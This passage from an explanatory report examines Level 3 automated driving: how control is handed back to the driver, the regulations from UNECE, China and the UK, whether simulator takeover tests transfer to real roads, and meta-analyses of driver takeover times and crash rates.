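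The car must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. It must have detected at least two of these signs within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a distinctive warning, followed by a takeover request if the driver hasn't reacted within 15 seconds. If a manufacturer used these limits in full, a driver who fell unconscious could go 55 seconds before the car began to stop: 30 for the signs to expire, 15 for the warning and ten for the request. At 120 km/h, the automation would drive the car 1.8 km in that time.

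A person can be awake and available without being ready to drive, so the regulation has a separate test of attention at the moment of takeover. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or in the mirrors, or if their head movements suggest that they are. The car can then require an inattentive driver to pull harder on the wheel before it gives up the steering. This should prevent some takeovers by drivers who aren't looking. But a glance at the road ahead is enough to count as attentive, so the car could still hand over to someone who, like most of the drivers in the BMW experiment, hasn't checked the lane they are about to swerve into.

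China's mandatory national standard GB 44721-2026, in force from July 2027, requires the car to monitor the driver's ability to take over. In January 2026, China's representative told the United Nations working party on automated vehicles that the country's regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. The statement appears in the meeting reports that accompany UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft of UN Regulation 185.

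Monitoring drivers strengthens the case for tests before release, because the manufacturer then has to show that drivers who pass the check can take over, rather than that every possible driver can. It also has to show that the check detects drivers who can't. This needs separate evidence, because a driver who is staring at the road while thinking about something else may pass every check of the eyes and head.

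### What an approval authority sees

Regulation 157 sets exact pass marks for the automation. When another car cuts in, for example, the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

*closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

at the moment the other car enters the lane, provided that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds. An inspector can stage this on a track and see whether the car passes.

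There is no such formula for the human's part of the handover. The request has to leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving, but the requirement doesn't specify how many drivers must be tested or what share must succeed. The manufacturer has to convince a technical service, an organisation that carries out approval tests, through its safety documentation and tests on a track and on public roads. A simulator study can support the documentation, and how much it counts depends largely on the assessors' judgement.

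The newer rules rely even more on judgement. The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 on 24 June 2026. The adopted text of UN Regulation 185 is available on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, while the global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), both require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person.

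Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the two regulations depend less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its monitoring of cars already on the road, and its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough). This suits the engineers' layered argument, because an assessor can weigh the driver tests together with everything else. A weak driver test also no longer fails automatically, as it would if the law required 20 successes out of 20.

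### How many people, and who decides

The regulations give no number, so the accompanying guidance is important. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is meant to help manufacturers and authorities read the rules in the same way and creates no new obligations. It is still a draft, and the working party sent a revised version to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

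The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal of 30 April, rewrites the draft's explanation of paragraph 7.3.2.14. According to its published summary, the new wording drops the references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size. "Sufficient" now refers to the scope of the tests on the "fall-back response". The proposal still encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and to justify how many they used.

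On the same day, the Commission submitted a companion proposal on paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.4, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It encourages manufacturers to supply the calculations and assumptions behind their choice of participant numbers, so the number of test drivers still matters. Under the proposal, test users should also reflect the range of behaviour, skills and characteristics of the system's likely users, and should not all be engineers. The two proposals seem to cover different parts of testing, with one paragraph dealing with the range of fallback situations and the other with the people.

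The companion text nonetheless only encourages a manufacturer to explain its sample. The manufacturer could choose 20 drivers or 200, and the authority would have to decide whether the explanation was good enough. Supporters can argue that a fixed number would be wrong for most systems. A car that hands over only at motorway exits, half a kilometre in advance, needs less evidence about drivers than one that hands over in road works. But without a fixed number, two authorities may accept quite different amounts of evidence for similar cars.

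### When the car does not know that it should hand over

A silent failure, in which the car doesn't detect that it has reached its limit, removes both protections described so far. The driver in the test responds to a takeover request, and the minimal risk manoeuvre starts when a driver ignores a request or when the car detects a severe failure. If the car detects nothing, it neither issues a request nor starts the manoeuvre.

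In the earlier invented example, five dangerous events remained out of 100,000 takeover requests. Suppose the same cars reach their limits another 100 times without detecting it, and half of these episodes end harmlessly because the driver happens to look up or the road is clear. The other 50 are dangerous, ten times as many as remained after a request. A better warning tone might reduce the five to two or three, but it would not prevent any of the 50 because the cars would not issue a warning.

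Regulation 157 requires the car to recognise all situations in which it needs to return control. The manufacturer must declare the types of situation, and the car must continuously check itself for failures. The British government made the same ability a condition for letting drivers look away. Its *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021), which compares Regulation 157 with British criteria, states that a driver need not monitor a car that drives safely by itself within its intended conditions and "can identify the boundaries of that domain".

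Requiring a car to recognise every limit does not show that it does. The manufacturer can list only the situations its engineers thought of, and a self-check detects a broken sensor more easily than an error by a working one, such as classifying a white trailer as sky. Supporters reply that tests of the automation should cover this problem, not takeover tests. Engineers can drive the software through millions of virtual kilometres, and a further Commission proposal on the guidance would let assessors run their own checks at the edge of the car's intended conditions or beyond it. Engineers can also stage silent failures in a driving simulator and measure how many people notice.

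This is a fair answer to the claim that takeover tests are useless, since no single test has to cover everything. But it makes the whole argument depend on how well the manufacturer has searched for limits that the car fails to recognise. Drivers who have been told they may look away are likely to do badly in a simulated silent failure. If they do, the manufacturer has no further safeguard to rely on and must make the failure itself extremely rare.

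A related gap remains when the car notices its limit too late. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked for changes to the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They want a car with a fallback user to bring itself to a safe state whenever there is too little time for a handover, rather than pass control to someone who is unprepared. They also want it to do so if the driver is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. They asked to expand the definition of "suitably engaged" to require that the driver has shown an appropriate response to the handover.

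These changes would strengthen the engineers' argument, because fewer outcomes would depend on how quickly a person reacts. They would not help when a car fails to detect its limit. For those cases, the new regulations rely on monitoring cars in service, which can reveal a dangerous pattern and lead to a correction, but this evidence comes from customers on public roads.

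## Two opposing views: only compare designs, or do not rely on handover

In their layered argument, the engineers use the simulator to test whether drivers regain control before the deadline. Many human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, accept simulator tests for choosing between designs, but think these tests cannot show that drivers using a particular design will respond fast enough. Other critics want the car to be safe whether or not anyone takes over, so that safety would not depend on the driver's response time.

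### Ranking designs and meeting a limit

Suppose a manufacturer tests two warnings against a limit of five seconds, and drivers on the road take 1.5 seconds longer to respond than drivers in the simulator, perhaps because they are more absorbed in a film they chose than volunteers are in a laboratory task.

| | Time in the simulator | Time on the road | Within 5 s on the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
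| Warning A | 3.0 s | 4.5 s | Yes |
| Warning B | 4.0 s | 5.5 s | No |

The simulator test correctly shows that A is faster than B, but it also wrongly suggests that B is fast enough. If a manufacturer relied on that result and sold a car with B, drivers would respond half a second too late, and at 120 km/h a car travels 17 metres in that time.

The manufacturer could correct a known error by adding 1.5 seconds to every result, but nobody knows the error for a car that is not yet on sale. To measure it, researchers would need takeover times from the same emergency on a real road, and if they could collect those safely, they would have little need for the simulator. They can measure the error in a harmless takeover, such as one before a motorway exit, and assume that it stays the same in an emergency. But people behave differently when they are frightened, so the error could be larger, smaller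 or in the opposite direction.

Even the ranking can be wrong if the simulator's errors for A and B differ by more than the one-second gap between them. Suppose A depends on a vibrating seat, which drivers notice immediately in a motionless simulator but less easily in a car that is already shaking. If the simulator underestimates the time for A by 2.5 seconds and for B by 1.0 second, the road times are 5.5 and 5.0 seconds, and B is the better warning. Comparisons are therefore safest between designs that differ in something the simulator reproduces well, such as the wording of a message.

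The law can also set a time limit. In Britain, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), the first part of the Automated Vehicles Act, defines a transition demand as a demand that the person take control within a period that starts with the demand. An assessor therefore has to know how long drivers take to regain control, not only which warning gets a faster response.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

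Regulators reply that simulator tests do not have to provide all the evidence. The new United Nations rules combine virtual, track and real-world tests. According to Inside Global Tech's legal overview, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the cars are on sale, manufacturers must report critical and significant events. Connected Automated Driving describes this reporting as a feedback loop for regulators.

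Track and road tests can make up for some of the simulator's weaknesses. A manufacturer might measure calm takeovers in the simulator and on the road, and check the emergency manoeuvre on a track with real braking forces. If calm takeovers took about as long on the road as in the simulator, an assessor would have more reason to believe the simulator's results for emergencies. Reports from customers' cars could later show whether that belief was justified.

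However, different kinds of evidence support each other only if they address the same question. A road test in which the automation never reaches its limit provides information about the automation but not about takeovers. A track test with a professional driver can show that the car hands over control as its designers intended, but not that a customer using a tablet will respond. A safety case could therefore contain thousands of virtual, track and road tests and still depend on a single simulator study for its evidence about ordinary drivers.

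### What the credibility rules check

Regulators also want proof that simulation tools are credible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers partial automation, describes in Annex 5 how a manufacturer can provide it. The annex lists five properties to assess: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, whether staff have the right training, and whether the tools suit their purpose.

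The manufacturer runs the same scenarios virtually and physically, compares the results, and justifies the remaining difference. It then estimates how uncertain the virtual results are and adds a safety margin if necessary. The assessor may test the complete tool and ask the manufacturer to repeat tests if the virtual and physical results do not match.

Applying this procedure to takeover times would answer much of the researchers' objection. If comparisons with the road suggested that simulator times could be up to 1.5 seconds too short, the manufacturer would have to add 1.5 seconds to every result. With an adjusted time of 5.5 seconds, Warning B would then fail before anyone had sold a car with it.

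But the annex does not describe such a check for people. It defines "driver-in-the-loop" testing, which typically takes place in a driving simulator and examines how people and automation interact. For validation, however, it lists models of the environment, the sensors and the vehicle, separately or in combination. The suggested measures compare the assistance system's performance in a virtual test with its performance in the real world. They include how often it detects an object, how the car's speed changes and when braking begins, but not takeover time or where drivers look.

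A manufacturer could therefore show that its simulated car brakes like the real one, and that simulated fog hides objects at the right distance, without checking whether people in the simulator respond as they would on a road. A strict assessor might still object, because the annex defines validation in terms of a tool's intended use, and a driving simulator is intended for studying drivers. But most of the annex consists of recommendations, so the assessor could cite this principle but could not demand a specific test.

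UN Regulation 185 and the parallel global technical regulation extend credibility checks to Level 3 and above. Under a June 2026 amendment to the global regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, published by the simulation software company rFpro, adds that manufacturers must state their assumptions and explain any differences between simulated and real results. Neither account mentions a comparison of drivers' responses.

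Such a comparison could fall under the general duty to explain discrepancies if assessors treat the people in a driving simulator as part of what it simulates. The structure of the rules does not settle this. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lists the safety of interactions between user and system separately from the testing environment. The draft guidance on recruiting test users who resemble future customers is more relevant, but it covers who sits in the simulator, not whether they behave there as they would on the road.

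The drafters are still working on how authorities should check compliance. In October 2026, the United Kingdom told them that Regulation 185 lacks specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

Manufacturers also object to the credibility rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American trade association, supports combining virtual, track and real-world tests but calls the draft's requirements for simulation "extremely prescriptive". Some cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also objects that the draft gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, which could leave manufacturers testing without a defined end. Sceptical researchers worry instead that, without a benchmark, an authority may be satisfied too soon.

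### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Better simulators would not satisfy critics who object to any reliance on handover. Their argument goes back to "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and stepped in when something went wrong.

She observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator has to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, and so needs more skill than usual. But operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do so.

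Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants manually would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. A Level 3 driver may have ten seconds to do the same. The comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't show how long a driver needs, because a motorway is much easier to take in than a chemical plant.

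Making the automation more reliable can worsen the problem. The introduction to UNECE's Regulation 171 warns that drivers tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less. They also get less practice at taking over. If a car issues only one takeover request a year, its owner may have forgotten what the signal means. A test participant who practised ten minutes earlier is in a very different position, however realistic the simulator is.

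Bainbridge thought that people could take over if the process could wait several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that nobody should build the process.

Her distinction matters for cars because Level 3 includes both slow and fast handovers. A driver who learns a few minutes before the automated stretch ends that it is ending has time to put the tablet away and watch the traffic, but a driver seven seconds from a wreck does not. Her argument therefore counts most against emergency handovers, which many simulator experiments study.

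### Google's trial with its own staff

Google came to a similar conclusion after a trial with its own employees around 2013. Volunteers used the company's self-driving Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They promised to watch the road throughout and knew that cameras in the car were filming them.

In its self-driving project's monthly report for October 2015, Google described how quickly people came to trust the technology. One volunteer turned round to look for a phone charger on the back seat while the car was travelling at 65 mph. John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that in-car cameras had also recorded people napping and putting on make-up. Google doubted that people who had stopped paying attention would understand the traffic around them well enough to take over, so it decided to develop cars that needed no driver.

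The trial is good evidence that instructions and cameras do not keep people attentive. It is weaker evidence against Level 3, because the volunteers had to supervise the car, as a Level 2 driver does. Google's account gives no takeover times, so it does not show how many volunteers would have responded too late. Google also had a commercial interest in driverless cars, which can carry people who cannot or do not want to drive.

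The doubt about whether the driver understands the traffic applies to both levels. A takeover request gets the driver's attention, but it doesn't make up for the minutes the driver spent not watching the road.

### Stopping as the alternative to a takeover

Supporters of Level 3 reply that its safety does not depend on a timely takeover, because the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new UN rules keep this principle but use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state the car must reach.

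Critics answer that stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous. Suppose heavy spray has blinded the car's camera, the car has stopped in its lane, and drivers behind can see only 100 metres ahead. A driver who arrives at 120 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road needs 161 metres to stop, and so hits the stationary car at about 89 km/h. A driver who had slowed to 80 km/h because of the spray would stop with 17 metres to spare. The danger of stopping therefore depends partly on other drivers, whom the manufacturer does not control.

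Reports from cars in service may not show how often this happens. In an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the new rules do not require manufacturers to report a car that reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The rules also do not define an unsafe stopping place, or require a report when the car comes into conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre. A companion SAE proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would clarify in the guidance that a car leaving its intended conditions must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a fallback user.

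A driverless car may also have to stop in a live lane, so this danger alone is not a reason to do without the driver. Suppose, using the invented figures from the engineers' argument, that one driver in ten fails to take over in a hard situation and one stop in twenty is dangerous. In 1,000 hard situations, a car that first tries to hand over to the driver has to stop 100 times, with five dangerous stops, while a car that never hands over has to stop all 1,000 times, with 50 dangerous stops.

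On these figures, asking the driver is ten times safer only if the other 900 drivers handle the situation well once they take control. If 45 of them, or one in twenty, swerve into another car or cause another dangerous event, the advantage disappears. The minimal risk manoeuvre doesn't help in these cases because the driver has responded and the car has given up control. A driver who reacts quickly without understanding the scene may therefore be more dangerous than one who does not react.

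Some regulators want the car to remain available as a backup during the handover. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted proposals that would require the automation to reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car could take back full control if the driver was not driving safely.

This would catch some bad takeovers if the car could still deal with the hazard. If it can, critics may ask why it involves the driver in an emergency at all. Supporters can answer that a car may be able to brake to a stop at road works without being able to drive through them. The driver would then take over to continue the journey, and the car could wait until the immediate danger has passed before requesting it. The two sides disagree little about that design, but they still disagree strongly about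 cars that need the driver to avoid a crash.

### Why manufacturers withdrew their systems

Stellantis, BMW and Mercedes-Benz have all retreated from Level 3, but the reported reasons are mainly commercial, so the retreat is not clear support for these critics. In an article on the market for automated driving, S&P Global reports that Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, citing high cost, complex validation and limited consumer interest.

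BMW is dropping its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, from the revised 7 Series in 2026. Joachim Post, the company's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. He said BMW would pursue the technology if viable business models emerged. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to remove Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS the same year.

The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. They also switched off regularly, which disappointed customers. S&P Global mentions slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while Level 3 is active as further obstacles. It does not report that drivers took over too slowly or that failed takeovers led to the withdrawals. The article mentions that validation is complex, which is the closest it comes to takeover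 tests, but it does not say whether testing drivers was the difficult part.

The manufacturers are not following Google's example either. BMW and Mercedes-Benz are putting more effort into advanced Level 2 systems, such as BMW's Motorway Assistant, which allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h. These systems avoid the Level 3 takeover request but rely on drivers to supervise continuously, which Google's volunteers failed to do. With fewer Level 3 cars on the road, researchers will also have fewer everyday takeovers to compare with their simulator results.

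### Five points in dispute

The two views differ on five points about what takeover tests can prove. The table lists what would have to be true for tests before release to be enough, and why critics doubt it.

| Point in dispute | For tests to be enough | Why critics doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to real roads | Simulator times match road times or differ by a known margin | The error may change with the design and the situation |
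| The slowest drivers | Tests reveal how slow they are, or the car stops safely for them | A small test can miss them, and stopping can be dangerous |
| Coverage of edge cases | A few hard scenarios can stand in for the rest | The worst case may be one that nobody listed or that the car fails to detect |
| Everyday behaviour | Owners are about as ready to take over as test participants | Months of uneventful driving may leave owners less attentive and out of practice |
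| Whether an early response means real control | Drivers who respond in time usually do the right thing | Drivers can steer or brake before they understand the scene |

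## What simulator tests have measured

Researchers have timed simulated takeovers under hundreds of conditions, but few have reported how often the drivers crashed. The evidence is therefore much stronger on how quickly people respond than on whether an early response means they have regained control.

### The average takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results. It covers 129 experiments with Level 2 automation or higher, nearly all in simulators, in which 4,556 people took over after a request or a hazard. Many experiments compared several conditions, so they yielded 520 mean takeover times. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

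The range is wide because the tasks had little in common. In one experiment, participants only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and participants took over after 19.8 seconds.

The average also depends on which situations researchers chose to test. More than half of the 520 means come from highly urgent situations, where they average 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. If researchers had tested low, medium and high urgency equally often, the overall average would have been about 3.1 seconds, judging from these data.

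Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, examined 36 simulator studies published in journals since 2015. The 150 mean takeover times from these studies average 2.61 seconds, and three quarters of them lie between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. In the Delft review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 2.65 seconds from ten experiments on time budgets. These averages are close, but the reviews draw partly on the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

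### What makes people slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of slow takeovers in three ways:

- **Within experiments**, they compared pairs of conditions that differed in one respect, such as the same scene with and without a tablet. This isolates the cause, but each comparison rests on only 4 to 17 experiments.
- **Between experiments**, they correlated takeover times with 18 features of the drivers, cars and situations. This uses all the data but can mislead. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering responded faster than drivers who only had to stay in their lane, because researchers usually made the harder situations more urgent.
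- **A statistical model** combined both approaches. It estimated the effects of several features at once and allowed for some experiments producing generally slower times than others.

The table shows the main results. The model's baseline is a typical test in which a Level 3 car issues an audible takeover request in an urgent situation, with no other traffic, while the driver is doing a visual task that leaves their hands free. The model's estimated mean takeover time for this test is 2.15 seconds.

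| Change | Average difference within experiments | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the hazard | +1.35 s | From 2.15 to 3.43 s |
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s | From 2.15 to 2.71 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | From 2.15 to 2.58 s |
| Visual task with free hands instead of no task | +0.29 s | From 1.95 to 2.15 s |
| Audible warning instead of a silent one | −1.41 s | From 2.66 to 2.15 s |
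| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not estimated |

The effects multiply in the model, so a driver holding a device in a low-urgency situation would take about 4.3 seconds, twice as long as in the typical test. The figures for audible warnings and traffic within experiments are less certain than the others because they come from five experiments or fewer.

Tasks that occupy the hands seem to affect takeover time more than tasks that involve only listening or thinking, which had no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which moving the arms from a task to the wheel took longer than noticing and understanding the request. They conclude that drivers should not be allowed to use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent, and that a mounted screen may be safer. Regulation 157's rule on entertainment does not cover handheld devices.

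In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, dense traffic delayed takeover more than talking on the phone did. The phone call changed mean takeover times by less than 0.4 seconds and shortened them in one group. Going from light to dense traffic added 0.9 to 1.0 seconds in every group, young or old, with or without the call. Drivers in dense traffic have to find a gap before they can steer into the next lane.

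Adding more signals to a takeover request soon stops making people respond faster. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds when the request was only visual, 1.88 seconds when it also vibrated, and 1.95 seconds when it had sound as well. A manufacturer that already uses an audible or vibrating request would therefore save little time by adding more signals.

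### Where the reviews disagree

A fourth review, by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, pooled 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3. According to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, it also examined how takeover time relates to driving afterwards. Like the 2019 review, the Athens review found that people respond faster when they get a takeover request and more slowly when they have a longer time budget. But it estimated that each extra second of budget increases takeover time by only 1.8 percent. On that estimate, five extra seconds of warning would delay an average response by about a quarter of a second.

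The two reviews differ on the direction of some effects. In the Athens analysis, takeover times were about 11 percent shorter with each step up in traffic and about 37 percent longer when the request was urgent. Zhang and colleagues found longer times in heavier traffic and shorter times when the request was urgent.

Differences in how the reviewers classified traffic and urgency may explain part of this. Comparing different experiments can also mislead, because if researchers who simulate dense traffic also tend to use alert drivers or simple manoeuvres, traffic will appear to make people take over faster. The experiment by Körber and colleagues is better evidence on traffic because it varied only the traffic in the scene. On urgency, experiments that directly varied the time budget mostly support Zhang and colleagues.

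The reviews also differ on the effect of age. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference between younger and older drivers, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. However, one experiment in the Delft review found a difference of 0.7 seconds when drivers were reading and the situation was not urgent. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by becoming less absorbed in the task.

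### People use the time they are given

The next table shows five experiments in which researchers varied the time budget. The takeover times come from the review by Liang and colleagues, and the last column is the budget minus the takeover time.

| Experiment | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Feng, 2017 | 4.5 s | 2.07 s | 2.4 s |
| | 7.5 s | 1.91 s | 5.6 s |
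| Dogan and colleagues, 2021 | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.7 s |
| | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.2 s |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 4 s | 1.75 s | 2.3 s |
| | 7 s | 1.79 s | 5.2 s |
| Shahini and colleagues, 2023 | 5 s | 2.05 s | 3.0 s |
| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.6 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.4 s |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.9 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.0 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.5 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.9 s |

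In most of these experiments, drivers took longer to respond when they had more time. Wu and colleagues' drivers took 2.07 seconds with a three-second time budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. With the longer budget, they evidently could have responded faster but didn't need to. However, Clark and Feng's drivers were slightly faster with the longer budget, and Huang and Pitts found almost no difference.

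Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern using psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction between how fast people can brake in ordinary driving and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a mean takeover time measures willingness as well as ability. The 19.8 seconds in the countdown experiment are almost no guide to how long those drivers would have needed in an emergency.

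A mean takeover time is therefore weak evidence that a car gives its driver enough warning. If a manufacturer measures a mean of 3.5 seconds with an 11-second budget, it can't conclude that a five-second budget would leave 1.5 seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers would probably respond sooner with less time, but they might also not check the mirror. The test has to use the same budget that the car will provide.

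The mean also leaves out people who never respond. Suppose three drivers need 2, 4 and 6 seconds to take over, however much warning they get. With seven seconds' warning, all three take over and their mean is 4 seconds. With five seconds' warning, the slowest driver hits the obstacle before responding, and the mean of the other two is 3 seconds. The shorter warning appears to make people faster, but the mean fell only because it excludes the driver who crashed. Zhang and colleagues note that some experiments had participants who never responded, and that leaving them out makes the mean too low.

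Even a comparison between two designs can mislead if it relies on mean takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, so a designer who looked only at the times would discard them. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that such requests could still help drivers understand the scene and respond better.

### How much time is enough

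Researchers in the Delft review recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Their recommendations differ partly because they tested different speeds and situations and had different aims. Wan and Wu tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Soares and colleagues report that the probability of a crash in that experiment levelled off near zero above 10 seconds. Older drivers told Yin and Pan that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

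In the ten experiments behind Liang and colleagues' average, the recommended time budget exceeded the takeover time by an average of six seconds. On these figures, drivers need most of the recommended budget after their first input. Regulation 157's ten seconds would leave a driver with an average response time about seven more seconds before the car began to stop by itself, provided the car would not reach the hazard sooner.

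Liang and colleagues argue that takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. The improvement is well supported, but the later decline is less certain because Wan and Wu's crash figures flattened out above 10 seconds rather than rising again. The case against very long budgets rests more on efficiency, comfort and the risk that a driver will dismiss an early request as a false alarm. These could become safety problems over months of use, but a short simulator session is unlikely to show that.

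### Quick responses with poor outcomes

Only eight of the 36 papers in the review by Soares and colleagues report how many drivers crashed. Four of the eight had no crashes, and crash rates in the other four ranged from 0 to 60 percent.

The reviewers sorted the results into four groups with similar test conditions. Two groups had almost the same mean takeover time but very different crash rates:

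| | Group with more demanding tests | Group with less demanding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time | 2.54 s | 2.64 s |
| Mean crash rate | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| Results in which drivers had to do another task | 70% | 51% |
| Results in which drivers had no other task | 6% | 32% |

Drivers in the first group responded slightly sooner, yet crashed about nine times as often. Soares and colleagues attribute the higher crash rate to that group's more demanding tests, which included more distraction. But the crash rates come from only ten sets of results in the first group and eight in the second, and the drivers did not all face the same hazards, so the comparison can't show how much distraction contributed. Still, a mean response time of about 2.6 seconds can accompany either a low or a high risk of crashing.

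A 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues more directly separated how quickly drivers take over from how well they do it. Drivers wrote e-mails, read the news or watched a video until they had to take over. All three groups faced the same events, which included lane markings disappearing and a gust of wind hitting the car. ISO reports that reading or watching a video made drivers steer worse but did not delay them in putting their hands back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues suggest that getting ready to steer may be largely a reflex, which would explain why it takes about the same time in different situations.

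A driver can grasp the wheel quickly and still fail to keep the car in its lane. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a gust pushes a car sideways at 0.3 metres per second, and the car has 0.85 metres of space on each side of its lane. Two drivers both grasp the wheel after 1.5 seconds, when the car has drifted 0.45 metres. One corrects the drift at once and stays in the lane. The other needs another 1.5 seconds to understand the situation, by which time the car has drifted 0.9 metres and crossed the line. A test that measured only the time taken to grasp the wheel would give both drivers the same score.

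Measuring the time until the first deliberate input would separate these two drivers, but it would not detect someone who steers promptly in the wrong direction or into an occupied lane. Where drivers look may be a better clue. In another experiment, Zeeb and colleagues sorted drivers into risk groups by how much they watched the road and how their gaze moved. According to Soares and colleagues, 45 percent of the high-risk drivers collided, compared with 15 percent of the low-risk drivers.

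The Athens review found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, more weaving within the lane and, to a moderate extent, more crashes. This doesn't prove that responding quickly causes crashes, because an obstacle three seconds away forces people to act quickly and brake hard, and is also more dangerous than one ten seconds away. Slowing drivers' responses without giving them more time would make takeovers more dangerous.

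The evidence on distraction is also mixed. Some experiments in the review by Soares and colleagues found that drivers came closer to a collision after doing another task, one found no relevant difference, and one found that certain tasks helped. Tasks may help when drivers would otherwise be bored. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, tasks kept younger drivers from becoming drowsy without harming their takeovers, but made older drivers' takeovers worse and did not make them more alert.

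### What predicted a smooth takeover in Delft

The Delft experiment, which varied the memory task and put 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles on each kilometre of road, also tested whether the same qualities make a takeover both fast and smooth. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang and colleagues examined two possible explanations for the differences between takeovers:

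- **Situational awareness** is how well the driver perceives and understands the surroundings and anticipates what comes next. The researchers measured it through ratings and eye movements.
- **Spare capacity** is the driver's ability to handle the task minus the demands of the task. They measured it through drivers' ratings of both, and through how long and how often drivers looked at the road, mirrors and display.

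They then trained a machine-learning model to predict each takeover from basic driver characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. If adding awareness or spare capacity reduced the model's error, that quality contained useful information about the takeover. The table gives the average error for four of the ten measures they studied.

| Measure | Driver characteristics only | With awareness | With spare capacity |
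|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.53 s | 0.46 s | 0.54 s |
| Takeover time | 1.01 s | 0.95 s | 0.90 s |
| Peak deceleration | 2.95 m/s² | 2.87 m/s² | 2.49 m/s² |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.82 s | 0.82 s | 0.80 s |

Awareness helped to predict how soon drivers looked up, but barely helped to predict how hard they braked. Spare capacity helped to predict how hard drivers braked, their peak acceleration and how far they turned the wheel, but barely helped to predict how soon they looked up. Drivers with little spare capacity took longer to take over and then handled the car more abruptly. Neither awareness nor spare capacity significantly improved predictions of how close drivers came to the obstacle.

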